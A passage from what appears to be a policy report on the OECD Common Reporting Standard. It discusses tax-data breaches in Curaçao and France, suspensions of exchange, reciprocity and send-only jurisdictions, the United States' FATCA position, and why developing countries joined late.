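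Curaçao stopped sending data although it reported no theft, whereas Bulgaria had continued after a confirmed theft of exchanged data. Curaçao's partners therefore lost, at least temporarily, a year of information about their residents' accounts on the island. They might accept this if the office could not be sure that its systems were clean, since a file from an infected network could carry errors or malicious software. Curaçao's Ministry of Finance still required banks to report their data for 2025 by 31 March 2026, so the records continued to accumulate on the island.

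An OECD team visited Curaçao from 29 September to 2 October 2025, and a final rating was due in November 2026, according to a seminar presentation by Curaçao's Ministry of Finance (2026). The team was probably reviewing how well the island's banks report accounts, because the Global Forum does not publish confidentiality ratings. If so, depositors could not tell from a good rating whether the tax office had become safer.

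The Orbitax headline about reciprocal exchange between Switzerland and Curaçao could mean that Switzerland had resumed sending data after the attack, or that it was about to send the island data for the first time. The second is possible because in 2020 Curaçao was among the jurisdictions that sent data to Switzerland but received none, as they did not yet fully meet the security requirements. Either way, Swiss officials must have been satisfied with the island's safeguards, since Swiss law now forbids sending data to a partner that fails the requirements.

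### France, 2026

Intruders got into French government records of taxpayers and bank accounts twice in 2026. Early in the year, hackers broke into part of FICOBA, the national register of bank accounts, and exposed information linked to about 1.2 million accounts, out of more than 300 million entries (Antoniuk, 2026, *France investigates tax authority breach after hacker claims 600,000 victims*).

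FICOBA lists accounts held in France, so it probably doesn't include the accounts in Jersey or Switzerland that partners report to the French. But it does include accounts that residents of other countries hold in France, so a Belgian resident with an account in Lyon could have been among the victims even if the thieves never accessed a file from the automatic exchange.

The second intrusion was into the tax administration itself, the Directorate General of Public Finances. An attacker using a stolen or misused identity viewed and extracted data on individuals and businesses. Officials noticed and cut off access in late June, but the public did not learn of the intrusion until mid-August, after a hacker claimed responsibility. The hacker claimed to have data on more than 600,000 people, including tax numbers, family circumstances and details of their tax status. In October, McCulloch (2026)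 wrote in *Hack of French tax data base possible because of weak systems* that a cybersecurity report had blamed weak access controls, which assessors check, among other things.

In Antoniuk's report, neither the French ministry nor the hacker mentions account data from other countries. That is weak evidence that the data was safe, because officials were still working out what the attacker had seen. According to the hacker, the break-in gave access to an internal tool for looking up people and companies. If that tool also displayed their foreign accounts, the attacker could have read those too.

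Antoniuk reports no partner that stopped sending data to France, but the article appeared one day after the ministry's announcement. Partners then had about six weeks before the yearly deadline, or longer if French officials had warned them in June. The OECD's latest table ends with 2025, when France sent data to 87 partners. Even a newer table would not show a suspension like Bulgaria's, because France would still send data to its partners.

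### Russia since 2022

Russia sent data to 69 partners in 2021. The OECD's table lists "No data" for each year since then, without explanation. Russia may have stopped sending data, or the OECD may only lack the figures.

Switzerland suspended exchange with Russia in September 2022, giving the attack on Ukraine as its reason, according to Swissinfo. That reason was unrelated to data security.

The Swiss decision departed from the position the government had taken two years earlier. In its 2020 report, the Federal Council wrote that political quarrels between other countries gave Switzerland no reason to stop exchanging data with any of them. A partner's poor record on human rights or the rule of law would count only if the problem was connected with taxation or the exchange of tax data, or led the partner to breach the standard substantially. Russia was then among the partners for which the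 Council had found no documented misuse.

Some states had already gone further. The United Kingdom was not exchanging data with Russia by 2020, and Canada had not started exchanging with Saudi Arabia. The Federal Council called these decisions purely political and expected reviewers to take them into account when assessing the two countries.

It is reasonable to argue that war is relevant to data security, because a government that breaks its most serious international obligations may also break a promise about bank data. The assessment is also a poor test of whether officials would hand an exiled critic's record to the security services.

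However, suspending exchange for political reasons also weakens the rule that protects small countries. If a sender can withdraw because it disapproves of a government's conduct, a poor country that has met all the assessors' requirements could still stop receiving data after a diplomatic dispute. A sender that suspends exchange for such reasons should at least publish them and explain how they affect the people whose account information it sends, so that others can judge whether it would treat a powerful partner the same way.

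### Do rich and poor states get the same treatment?

Belgium and Germany stopped sending account data to Bulgaria, even though it was a fellow EU member. In 2019 Switzerland withheld data from three EU states, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania, because they did not meet the requirements on confidentiality and security. According to Swissinfo, it withheld data from Belize, Costa Rica, Curaçao, Montserrat, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for the same reason that year, and 14 jurisdictions were in this position in 2021.

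These figures show that Switzerland was willing to apply the entry requirements to European neighbours. They are weaker evidence about responses to breaches, because a country can fail the requirements without having suffered a theft. Bulgaria is the only one of the eight known to have lost exchanged data by then, and it is one of the EU's poorer members. None of the cases involves a rich state with a confirmed theft of exchanged data, so it is not yet known whether partners would cut off Germany or Japan as quickly.

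The closest comparison is between Curaçao and France. Intruders got into the tax administrations of both, and neither government is known to have confirmed a leak of exchanged data. Curaçao's exchanges stopped, while the reports on the French case describe no halt. Factors other than favouritism towards a large state could explain the difference. Ransomware shut down part of Curaçao's office, while the French intruder copied records from systems that kept running. Curaçao also had a history of falling short of the requirements, and it may have chosen to stop.

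Still, governments have more to lose from a quarrel with France than with a small island, and this could influence them even if nobody says so. Outsiders can't test this suspicion because the Global Forum doesn't publish its security findings, and the yearly figures don't help either. Mishcon de Reya's *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026) mentions cyber-attacks involving tax data in Australia, Indonesia, Spain, Chile and Uruguay, among other countries. All five sent data to more than 80 partners in 2025, but so did Bulgaria, whose figures didn't show a suspension.

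The Global Forum could remove much of this doubt by publishing a list of suspensions, with start and end dates and a short reason for each. The list would not need to describe any technical weakness. Poor countries could use it to check whether partners took longer to resume exchanges with them than with rich countries.

A rule that treats all countries alike can still burden some more than others. A large tax administration can hire specialists within days and replace a faulty system within months. A small one may have to wait for foreign help, as Curaçao did, and then for money. If exchange resumes only after a satisfactory review, the poorer authority will probably stay cut off longer after the same attack. The OECD offers assistance to close the gaps, and for a poor country the speed of that help matters as much as the fairness of the decision to suspend the exchange.

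### The call for a moratorium

On 15 August 2026, two days after France confirmed the break-in at its tax administration, Noseda asked the OECD for a temporary moratorium on the CRS and an independent security audit. The request also covered the Common Transmission System and registers of companies' real owners. He had made a similar request to EU bodies earlier that month, citing attacks on national registers and reports of cyber-attacks by AI agents. Noseda has campaigned against bulk collection of financial data for about a decade, and the letter is advocacy.

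Noseda says the OECD has consistently refused to engage with these concerns, and in October 2025 he wrote that the firm had received no acknowledgement of its earlier letters. The OECD did defend its assessments in general terms after the Bulgarian breach.

A moratorium would be a poor remedy for the risk that Noseda describes. It would stop reports to well-protected tax authorities as well as careless ones, so people who hide money abroad would go unreported for a year or more. Authorities would also still hold every record they have received since 2017, and these would be just as useful to a thief. Suspending one country at a time does much less harm, provided that partners learn of breaches early.

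The request for an independent audit is stronger, because the assessors work for participating tax administrations and the public can't read their findings. An outside auditor could examine how the assessors approved Bulgaria and whether they have since checked for the same weaknesses elsewhere. In October 2025 Noseda also asked how many jurisdictions had suffered breaches of CRS data and how many had seen transfers stopped. The OECD could publish both numbers without helping hackers.

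John Harrington, a lawyer at the firm Dentons, told Tax Notes in 2019 that he questioned whether governments collect and send too much information, though he did not think automatic transmission was at fault. He said tax agencies end up with a great deal of information that they don't need but that hackers know how to use. This is especially true of old records. If an authority deletes foreign account data once it can no longer use it to correct a tax return, a thief who gets in will find a few years of balances and addresses instead of a decade's worth.

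## Does a country have to send data in order to receive it?

Under the CRS, a country has to send account data to receive any. Some jurisdictions send data and receive none, and the OECD calls them "non-reciprocal". Critics use the same word for the opposite arrangement. In *"The end of bank secrecy"?* (2014), Knobel and Meinzer of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, complained that the standard had no provisions on "non-reciprocity" for developing countries, meaning a right to receive data first and send it later. The terms "send-only" and "receive-only" avoid the confusion.

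| Position | Sends | Receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | Yes | Yes | Germany, Jersey, Ghana since 2022 |
| Send-only | Yes | No | Cayman Islands, United Arab Emirates, Ghana from 2019 until 2022 |
| Receive-only | No | Yes | Nobody under the CRS; the United States comes close under FATCA |
| Neither | No | No | Egypt, Tanzania, Viet Nam |

Under the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*, authorities both send and receive data unless they are listed in Annex A, which is for jurisdictions that "send, but not receive". The agreement has no annex for states that receive without sending, although critics have asked for such a status for poor countries. Its members could add one only by consensus among all the authorities for which the agreement is in effect, so a single financial centre could block the change.

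Countries that neither send nor receive data are mostly poor. The OECD's December 2025 list of commitments, *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2025), includes 42 developing countries that had set no date for their first exchange. If Ama lived in Dar es Salaam instead of Accra, Revenue Jersey would have no partner in Tanzania to send her record to.

### Jurisdictions that only send

A government that levies no income tax has little use for details of its residents' foreign accounts, because it has no tax returns to check them against. The OECD treats two-way exchange as the principle in its commentary on the sister agreement for crypto-assets, and gives a state without an income tax as its example of an exception. Other jurisdictions have to send data, and bear the cost of doing so, but receive none until they meet the confidentiality requirements.

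The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Erläuterungen* (2026), the notes to Austria's yearly list of partners, name 26 send-only jurisdictions and give both reasons for the group as a whole, not for each jurisdiction. Germany has 25, and according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Finanzamt bekommt automatisch Kontodaten aus 118 Ländern* (2026), they have declared that they do not want data. The newspaper names the Bahamas, Bahrain, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Anguilla, Brunei, the Turks and Caicos Islands and Vanuatu have no personal income tax either, so they probably made the same choice.

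The reasons are less clear for the other 13 on Austria's list. They are Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Lebanon, Macau, the Marshall Islands, Montserrat, Nauru, New Caledonia, Niue, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Samoa, Sint Maarten, and Trinidad and Tobago. Lebanon and Trinidad and Tobago do tax income, so they may have fallen short of the security requirements, though a state could also decline the data because it lacks the staff to use it. Reviewers found that Nauru and Niue have no financial institutions required to report, so in practice they send nothing either.

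In 2022, Switzerland received data from 27 jurisdictions without sending them any, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 101 countries on around 3.4 million financial accounts*. Of these, 14 did not yet meet the requirements on confidentiality and data security, and the other 13 had chosen not to receive data. Blick's *Schweiz jagt Steuersünder in Deutschland und Zypern* (2026) reported 26 such jurisdictions for 2025 but did not break the total down by reason.

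Jurisdictions can leave the send-only group. In 2019 and 2020, the Swiss government considered that Aruba, Belize, Costa Rica, Curaçao and Grenada fell short of the requirements. By 2026, Austria listed all five as meeting the conditions to receive its data. Montserrat and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which had also fallen short in 2019, were still send-only.

Under the multilateral agreement, each authority tells the secretariat whether its jurisdiction belongs in Annex A, the list of jurisdictions that send data but do not receive it. The authority must promptly report any later change, and the OECD publishes the list. Authorities do not have to give a reason, so a reader of the annex can't distinguish a tax haven that chose not to receive data from a poor country that is still repairing its systems.

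The status also affects which records banks hand over. Austrian banks report only on residents of states to which Austria sends data, so that the tax office doesn't collect records that nobody will use. This protects residents of Bahrain, whose details never leave the bank. It is a disadvantage for a country that hopes to pass the assessment soon, because Austria's tax office will have no records from the years before it passes. Switzerland, by contrast, collected and kept the records of residents of Aruba and Grenada until the two were ready.

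Knobel and Meinzer saw a loophole in send-only status for tax havens. The havens arranged for nobody to collect the data, when they could have received it and thrown it away. Suppose a German who evades tax buys a residence certificate from a Gulf state and shows it to a bank in Vienna. If the bank accepts the certificate, it files no report, and neither the Austrian nor the German tax office learns that the account exists. If Austria collected data on residents of every country, investigators could at least find the record later. But Austria would then be storing the details of many honest people to catch a few tax evaders. It would be better for banks to check such certificates more carefully.

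### The case for reciprocity

The oldest argument for reciprocity is that if Jersey's banks reported their foreign customers and a rival centre's banks did not, customers with something to hide could move their money to the rival. The Global Forum therefore invited all its members, except developing countries without a financial centre, to commit to a timetable. According to the OECD, around 100 jurisdictions committed in 2014 to start exchanging data in 2017 or 2018. The Forum also looks for newcomers whose banks have become important. In 2025 it identified Morocco, which it expects to start exchanging by 2028.

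This argument explains why a financial centre must send data whether or not it wants any back, but not why a country must send data in order to receive it. Two other arguments support that requirement.

A government that makes its banks report on foreign customers has to persuade its parliament that the effort is worthwhile, which is easier when it receives data in return. Switzerland sent its partners information on about 3.8 million accounts in 2025 and received information on about 3.5 million. Reciprocity also puts pressure on partners that are slow to deliver. Swissinfo reported that in the first Swiss exchange, in 2018, the tax administration delayed its data for Australia and France because technical problems had kept them from delivering theirs.

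Requiring countries to send data also discourages free riding. Governments would like to see their residents' foreign accounts, but many would prefer to spare their own banks the work of reporting. If countries could receive data without sending any, some would do so, and the amount of data available to receive would shrink over time.

Both arguments are strong for Switzerland or Singapore and much weaker for a country whose banks hold few foreign deposits. The Global Forum accepted part of this point when it let developing countries without a financial centre choose their own starting date. It would not have left the date open if it believed that secret deposits would flow into Malawi or Burkina Faso. Yet once such a country decides to join, it has to report on foreign customers just as Switzerland does. The best defence of applying the same rule to everyone is that a country's position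 can change. Morocco, for example, volunteered to start in 2025 as an ordinary developing country and missed that date. In the same year, the Forum decided that Morocco's participation mattered to everyone else.

### What a country pays before it learns anything

Zambia has committed to its first exchange in 2028. Before then it must put in place the reporting law and technical system that every participant needs, supervise its banks' reporting and pass the confidentiality assessment. Apart from the security work, these tasks concern foreigners' accounts in Zambia, but the revenue Zambia hopes to recover depends on accounts its own residents hold in places like London and Zurich.

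Much of the cost of sending data is fixed. A bank with 30 foreign customers needs nearly the same forms, staff training and software as a bank with 3,000. But the value of the reports to partners depends on the number of accounts. A poor country may therefore spend a great deal on reporting to Norway even if its banks have no Norwegian customers.

The revised CRS adds to the work because it has extra data fields and a new file format, and the OECD expects countries that start in 2027 or later to apply it from the beginning. Countries already exchanging may take up to three years longer to change over, and 40 of 124 jurisdictions planned to use some of that time, including some that had been exchanging since 2017. The members of the multilateral agreement share its administrative costs equally, so a small state would pay as much as Germany, although some countries qualify for an exemption.

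This work has some benefits for the country that does it. Officials who have checked their own banks' reports will recognize typical errors in files from abroad, and better security also protects domestic taxpayers. But the benefits can come late, as they did for Ghana. These costs may be one reason many developing countries joined late or have not joined.

### The United States

The United States collects account data from foreign banks without taking part in the CRS. Knobel and Meinzer explain that this works because FATCA imposes a 30% withholding tax on those who don't participate. Few banks that handle American investments could afford the tax, so the United States could demand data without offering an equal amount in return. The OECD's list of commitments includes the United States only in a footnote, not under any year.

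The Treasury drew up its first model agreements in two versions. Under both, the partner's banks report American customers to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the reciprocal version, Model 1A, the IRS sends some data back. Under Model 1B, it doesn't have to send any. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2012 that the reciprocal version was only for countries that had a tax treaty or information exchange agreement with the United States and whose confidentiality protections the Treasury and the IRS considered sufficient, which they would decide case by case. The United States thus judges data security itself before it sends anything, without waiting for the Global Forum.

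Under Model 1A, the US sends less data than it receives. Suppose a German has a savings account in New York. The IRS sends Germany her name and address, the name of the bank, the account number and the interest for the year, but not the balance. If she has an investment account instead, the IRS reports dividends and other income from American sources that US rules already require payers to report, but not the proceeds when she sells shares. If she holds the account through a Delaware company, the IRS reports nothing about her. German banks, by contrast, report the balances of American customers and identify the American owners of passive companies.

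The United States acknowledged this imbalance in the agreements. According to The Tax Adviser, the reciprocal version includes a policy commitment to pursue regulations and support legislation for "equivalent levels of exchange". The first exchanges followed in 2015. A note in the OECD's table *Exchanges of information under the AEOI Standard* (January 2026) still repeats the commitment and does not report that the United States has fulfilled it.

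Legal 500's *Der neue automatische Informationsaustausch (AIA)* (2026), a law firm's article from November, describes the United States as the only country not adopting the new reporting standard for crypto-assets for now. The United States is considering bilateral arrangements instead.

Switzerland has had to wait even for limited reciprocity. Under an agreement known as Model 2, Swiss banks report American customers directly to the IRS if the customers consent. If a customer refuses, the IRS has to ask the Swiss authorities for the information. A newer agreement will replace this with automatic exchange in both directions, so the Swiss tax administration will receive data on Swiss taxpayers from the IRS (KPMG, 2026). The two countries signed it in 2024. In June 2026 the Swiss government confirmed that it would not take effect before January 2029, according to FinTech Global's *Comply Exchange's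 August report tracks global tax shake-up* (2026).

The United States is therefore an obvious choice for depositors who want to avoid reports. Knobel and Meinzer warned in 2014 that it was positioning itself as a "monopolistic secrecy jurisdiction". That description overstates the secrecy available to a German with a savings account in her own name, since the German tax office will see the interest and can ask about the rest. It is more accurate for people who own accounts through American companies, and for residents of countries without a reciprocal agreement with the United States.

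The American exception also weakens the claim that a state must give data to get it. States without the power to tax foreign banks have to offer their own data. A poor country can't threaten foreign banks with a 30% tax, and its partners have the least need for the data it can offer.

### How states choose their partners

Signing the multilateral agreement doesn't start any exchange. The OECD's *Who can sign the MCAA?* explains that a jurisdiction may sign before ratifying the underlying treaty, and that the start dates it gives are only intended dates. Data flows only between jurisdictions that have named each other as partners.

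The OECD publishes the pairs of jurisdictions that have named each other as partners, but only other signatories can ask to see each jurisdiction's list of intended partners. If a poor country named Switzerland two years before Switzerland named it, the public would see only that the two had no agreement in effect during that time. Outsiders therefore cannot count the unanswered requests, although the duty to exchange with every interested appropriate partner depends on prompt replies.

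Governments usually give their banks two lists of countries. *Jurisdictions committed to the CRS*, from New Zealand's Inland Revenue, defines participating jurisdictions as those that send data to New Zealand and reportable jurisdictions as those that receive data from it. Inland Revenue adds countries to the second list as the Global Forum completes its reviews or as the countries fix deficiencies. The Ghana Revenue Authority's *List of Participating Jurisdictions Under the CRS MCAA* (2025) includes Anguilla, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. None of the five appears in its *List of Reportable Jurisdictions for the 2026 CRS Exchanges* (2026), because they don't take data. Curaçao does appear there, even though it had suspended its exchanges in 2025.

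The lists are an imperfect guide to what governments actually send. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Verordnung des Bundesministers für Finanzen zu § 91 Z 2 GMSG* (2026), which contains both of Austria's lists, includes Russia among 63 jurisdictions that meet the conditions for receiving data. But Austria has kept exchange with Russia suspended since March 2022 on grounds of public policy. Austrian banks still have to file reports on residents of Russia, and whether Austria ever forwards them depends on political developments. Countries' lists also disagree with each other. Guernsey added Qatar to its reportable jurisdictions for 2025 data, according to RegFollower, while Austria and Germany still counted it as send-only. Qatar may have decided to start receiving data, or Guernsey may have told its banks to prepare early.

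According to Knobel and Meinzer, the Swiss government originally intended to make agreements only with countries that had close economic ties to Switzerland and were promising markets for its financial industry. Very few poor countries would have qualified. Switzerland later joined the multilateral agreement, and the duty to exchange with all interested appropriate partners now limits its freedom to choose, though it can still influence when an exchange begins.

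Until the end of 2025, the Swiss parliament had to approve each new partner. The government proposed eight: Armenia, Cameroon, Mongolia, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay, Rwanda, Senegal and Tunisia. Of the 33 responses to its consultation, only the one from the Swiss People's Party opposed the plan, according to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026). The cantons supported it on condition that each partner be checked before any data left the country. The Federal Council gained the power to name partners in January 2026, and in November it approved Armenia and Rwanda, with exchange to begin in 2028.

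Before Switzerland first exchanges data with an approved partner, it checks again whether the partner meets the standard, especially on data security and confidentiality, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council initiates consultation on automatic exchange of information*. Rwanda therefore has to satisfy the Global Forum's assessors first and then Swiss officials. Austria does not announce such a check separately, but it also sends data only if the partner still meets the conditions at the time.

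The second check has some value because officials may notice just before the first delivery that a security team has dissolved since the Global Forum's assessment. Switzerland also published the results of its checks in 2020, so outsiders can examine its reasoning, whereas the Global Forum's findings are confidential.

But any delay hurts the poorer partner. Austria planned its first two-way exchange with Rwanda for September 2026, about two years before the Swiss one can begin. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since banks must collect a year of data before the tax administration can send it. The rest comes from Swiss procedure and should shrink now that the Federal Council makes the decision. Switzerland moved faster with Uganda, which it listed for exchange in both directions with effect from January 2026, as RegFollower reported, less than a year after Uganda was due to start sending data.

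### What the first-year figures show

In 2025, their first year of sending data, Armenia sent to 21 partners, Uganda to 39 and Rwanda to 49, while many European states sent to between 85 and 90. Comparing these figures with the total number of participants overstates the gap, because some participants send data but do not receive it. Germany's ministry lists 118 partners, but 25 of them only send. Germany sent data to 89 of the other 93 in 2025, nearly all it could.

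Newcomers usually build their networks over several years. Peru began with 15 partners in 2020 and had 81 by 2024, and Nigeria went from 25 to 81 between 2020 and 2025. Kenya, however, reached 64 partners in its first year, 2024, and had the same number a year later.

The figures are a poor measure of how much data each country sends. The OECD counts a partner even if the sending country's banks had no accounts to report for that partner's residents, so Rwanda's 49 partners may include many for which it had nothing to report. Technical problems can lower the count, since a recipient may reject a faulty file.

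The number of partners a country sends data to is a poor guide to what it receives. The Cayman Islands sent data to 84 partners in 2025 and chose to receive none. Ghana sent data to 56 in 2019 and received none. Armenia sent data to only 21 partners but could have received it from more, because send-only centres such as Bermuda can report to Armenia without being counted among the 21. It could also have received data from fewer, if some partners were late or had found no Armenian customers.

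A finance minister deciding whether joining is worth the expense would find it useful to know how many partners sent the country data, on how many accounts, and how soon after it began sending its own. Switzerland publishes the first two figures for itself. The OECD's table covers only what each jurisdiction sends.

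## Why did developing countries join late?

When the Global Forum set its first deadlines in 2014, it exempted developing countries that had no financial centre. These countries endorsed the standard in principle, but many still had no starting date at the end of 2025. The confidentiality requirement explains some of this delay, but the exemption, the work of collecting data at home and the low priority many governments gave the project probably explain more.

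### The pattern since 2014

The Global Forum (2017) gave two reasons for the exemption. Countries without a financial centre posed little risk to others because tax evaders were unlikely to move their money there, and these countries needed more time to build up their tax administrations with outside help. The OECD, in *Unleashing the potential of automatic exchange of information for developing countries* (2021), counted 28 developing economies among the roughly 100 jurisdictions that committed to start in 2017 or 2018, but eight of the 28 belonged to the G20 and most of the others were financial centres.

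The table below lists the developing countries that the Forum had not asked to commit and that joined voluntarily, by the year they first sent data according to the OECD.

| First year of sending data | Voluntary joiners |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Azerbaijan, Pakistan |
| 2019 | Ghana |
| 2020 | Albania, Nigeria, Peru |
| 2021 | Ecuador |
| 2022 | Jamaica, Maldives |
| 2023 | None |
| 2024 | Georgia, Kenya, Moldova, Ukraine |
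| 2025 | Armenia, Rwanda, Uganda |

Only 16 countries joined in this way in eight years, seven of them in the last two. Several began later than planned. Ghana had aimed for 2018, Nigeria for 2019, the Maldives for 2020 and Uganda for 2023.

The OECD (2026) reported in March that 54 of the 129 committed jurisdictions were developing countries and that 41 of the 54 had begun exchanging. These totals include large middle-income economies such as Brazil, China and India, which the Forum asked to commit. Only two of the 41, Rwanda and Uganda, were low-income countries under the World Bank's 2025 classification. There were about 25 low-income countries, so fewer than one in ten had begun exchanging.

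Africa has most of the world's low-income countries. Eight African countries were exchanging data at the end of 2025, and another six had committed to start, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes* (2026). The Global Forum has 39 African members, so the other 25 had not committed to a date.

### Did poor countries have less to gain?

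Relative to GDP, residents of poor countries seem to hold about as much money offshore as residents of rich countries, so a lack of offshore wealth probably doesn't explain why poor countries stayed out. *Offshore tax evasion in developing countries* (Johannesen 2024) reports that bank deposits in the havens that publish figures came to just under 1.5% of GDP in the poorest countries and just over 1% in the richest. Estimates that also cover shares and bonds, and that try to identify the people behind shell companies, put offshore financial wealth at around 10% of GDP at every income level.

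Richer countries were more likely to participate in automatic exchange. Using data from 2023, before Rwanda and Uganda began participating, Johannesen found that no low-income country had adopted it. The share that had adopted it was below 15% among lower-middle-income countries, below 40% among upper-middle-income countries and above 80% among high-income countries.

Estimates of offshore wealth are rough. The deposit figures miss money that people hold through companies, and the broader estimates are for 2007 and depend on strong assumptions. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for rich people in poor countries to be keeping almost nothing abroad.

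Relative to their tax revenue, poor countries have more at stake than rich ones. The Global Forum wrote in 2017 that lower-income countries collect about 10 to 14% of GDP in tax, while high-income countries collect 20 to 30%. If offshore wealth equals 10% of GDP in both groups, it amounts to 70 to 100% of a year's tax revenue in the poorer group and a third to a half in the richer one.

Johannesen's results do not rule out that the gain from joining was too small in absolute terms. If residents of a country with a GDP of $10 billion hold $1 billion offshore, earn 4% a year on it and owe 25% tax on that income, perfect enforcement would bring in $10 million a year. Under the same assumptions, a $4 trillion economy would collect $4 billion. Since much of the cost of joining is fixed, a small, poor country could lose as large a share of its revenue to offshore tax evasion as a rich one and still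 have less reason to join.

Some of the wealth is also in forms that the exchange doesn't cover, such as property. Johannesen found that residents of poorer countries owned more property in Dubai, relative to GDP, than residents of richer ones. Banks report accounts under the CRS, so a flat that a minister owns outright would not be reported.

Governments also had little evidence of the benefits in 2014. Developing countries were often unaware of the benefits or unconvinced by them, according to the Global Forum's plan for bringing them in, *Automatic Exchange of Information* (2014). Later evidence was favourable overall. In 2022 developing countries received information on accounts worth nearly €2.9 trillion and sent it on accounts worth nearly €0.5 trillion, according to the OECD's *Update on the Implementation of the 2021 Strategy on Unleashing the Potential* (2023). They had identified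 about €36 billion in extra revenue since 2014. But these totals include the G20's developing members, so a small country couldn't infer its own gain from them.

### What the exemption changed

Campaigners blamed the designers of the standard for the delay. Knobel and Meinzer (2014) argued in *Automatic Exchange of Information* that the OECD had in practice excluded developing countries from the design. The OECD and the Global Forum did survey countries on their needs, but Knobel and Meinzer thought the survey came far too late to influence the rules.

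The timetable made a difference. Of the 28 developing economies that committed to start by 2018, 20 did so on time. Most of the 20 had financial centres, and the OECD says they faced outside incentives to keep their promises. Only two voluntary joiners, Azerbaijan and Pakistan, sent data in 2018. The comparison overstates the timetable's effect, because the countries with a deadline tended to be richer and had more experience with foreign customers.

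Some of the income pattern Johannesen found was a product of the 2014 decision, in which the Forum gave every high-income member a deadline and exempted most poor ones. There would probably have been a large gap in participation by 2023 even if poor governments had been as willing as rich ones.

Deadlines did not always get countries to start exchanging information. Among the countries that the Forum later judged important enough to need a deadline, Kazakhstan and Thailand started, but Jordan and Montenegro, which were due to start in 2023, had not done so by 2025. Trinidad and Tobago has missed its original date of 2018 by seven years.

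The effect of leaving developing countries out of the design is harder to measure, but with more influence they might have changed the reciprocity rule. Almost 70% of respondents to the Global Forum's 2014 survey said they would send data to a developing country, or consider doing so, without receiving any back. Many partners might have managed without a poor country's reports, yet the multilateral agreement had no arrangement for countries to receive data without sending any.

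### Not ready or not willing?

Pascal Saint-Amans, then head of the OECD's tax centre, said in May 2014 that most developing countries were "not yet ready and most of them don't want it". In *Developing countries not ready to join tax evasion crackdown*, on the website of the South African trade law centre tralac, he adds that a significant number had told the OECD they saw no benefit in it for themselves.

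He also said that some tax authorities did not automatically receive information about their own citizens. If Ghanaian banks had never sent bulk reports to Ghana's tax office, the office would have had no routine for comparing such reports with tax returns when Ama's record arrived from Jersey. Banks that had never reported their local customers would also be new to reporting foreign ones, so domestic bank secrecy could delay a country's entry even if its government wanted to join.

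Saint-Amans's claim about willingness fits less well with the Global Forum's survey, which drew replies from 37 developing countries outside the G20, the EU and the group of early adopters. Only 14% had no plans to start exchanging automatically. About half planned to start but did not know when, and about a third expected to start within three years. But governments could say they planned to start without consequence, and the large group without a date is consistent with weak commitment.

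Knobel and Meinzer ran their own survey for the Tax Justice Network to challenge Saint-Amans. They published it in June 2014 with answers from eight developing countries: Argentina, China, Costa Rica, Honduras, Liberia, Morocco, Pakistan and Uganda. All eight saw automatic exchange as a useful addition to exchange on request, and seven thought a country could introduce both at once. Knobel and Meinzer concluded that the answers proved the OECD "flat wrong".

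The officials surveyed cited limited capacity most often as an argument against joining. The figures were 28% for analysing the data received, 27% for setting up local collection so that the country could reciprocate, and 26% for difficulties with information technology. These can't be shares of the countries, because with eight countries every share would be a multiple of 12.5%. They may be shares of all the answers or of points in a ranking. The three figures are too close to show which problem was the most serious.

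The sample is too small to support a claim about most developing countries, and interested governments were probably more likely to reply. What the eight countries did later is more informative. Argentina, China and Costa Rica started in 2017 or 2018, along with other jurisdictions that had accepted the common timetable. Of the other five, Pakistan began in 2018 and Uganda in 2025, while Honduras, Liberia and Morocco had not started by the end of 2025. At least some countries were therefore really interested in 2014, but that interest often didn't lead to an early start.

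### The work before a first exchange

A country needs a treaty before it can exchange information, and in 2014 many developing countries lacked one. The Global Forum noted that relatively few had signed the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters. Even fewer had signed the multilateral agreement under it. Urinov (2015), in *Developing Country Perspective on Automatic Exchange of Tax Information*, counted about half a dozen signatories among 140 developing countries.

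The gap then closed quickly. African countries had 685 bilateral relationships for exchanging tax information in 2013 and 3,262 in 2019, mainly because more of them joined the Convention, according to the African Tax Administration Forum's *Significant progress made in fighting tax evasion and illicit financial flows*. By May 2023 the Convention was in force in all 48 developing countries that had set a date, and in seven of the 11 that were receiving help but had not yet set one. The lack of a treaty may explain why a country was absent in 2015, but not why those seven were still absent in 2023.

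Preparing domestic law and technology delayed developing countries. The Global Forum's 2014 survey found that tax authorities expected information technology to be their biggest cost, followed by staff. In 2023 the OECD said that one of the main difficulties was translating very technical rules into domestic law, and that poor coordination between finance and justice ministries had often delayed this. Another main difficulty was buying the portal through which banks file their reports. Of the 13 developing countries due to start between 2023 and 2026, four had both an act and detailed regulations, five had only the act, and four had neither.

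FATCA provides a rough test of whether collecting the data was too difficult. By August 2014, 24 developing countries outside the G20 and the OECD, none of them financial centres, had agreed to implement this American law, which meant their banks had to look for American customers. By 2025 nine of the 24 had sent data under the CRS: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Colombia, Georgia, Jamaica, Moldova, Peru, Thailand and Ukraine. The other 15, including Algeria, Honduras and Serbia, had not.

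Some poorer countries accepted the work of finding foreign customers under FATCA, the US reporting law, when refusal exposed their banks to a 30% tax, so the work was manageable for them given enough pressure. But FATCA covers only Americans, and under some agreements the banks report directly to the United States, so the local tax authority gains no experience.

Johannesen suggests that poor countries hold back because of the work needed to use the data once it arrives. A tax authority must match each foreign report to a taxpayer, decide which differences from what the taxpayer declared look like evasion, and audit those cases. Many reports lack a taxpayer number, and some differences are the bank's mistake. A rich country's tax authority can put more people on this work, so it gets more from the same data.

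Johannesen presents this as a hypothesis, and some evidence supports it. The Global Forum's 2014 survey included 17 developing countries that had already received data automatically under earlier arrangements. They found it less useful than developed countries did, largely because they had limited capacity to match and use it.

Even a tax authority with few auditors can gain revenue from the exchange if rich residents believe that it will find them. Of the €36 billion in revenue that developing countries had identified by 2022, about €35.6 billion came from voluntary disclosure programmes, in which taxpayers came forward before they were caught, and only about €0.6 billion came from using the data. These gains may not last, since taxpayers who see that the authority does not use the data will have little reason to stay honest.

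### Politics and local interests

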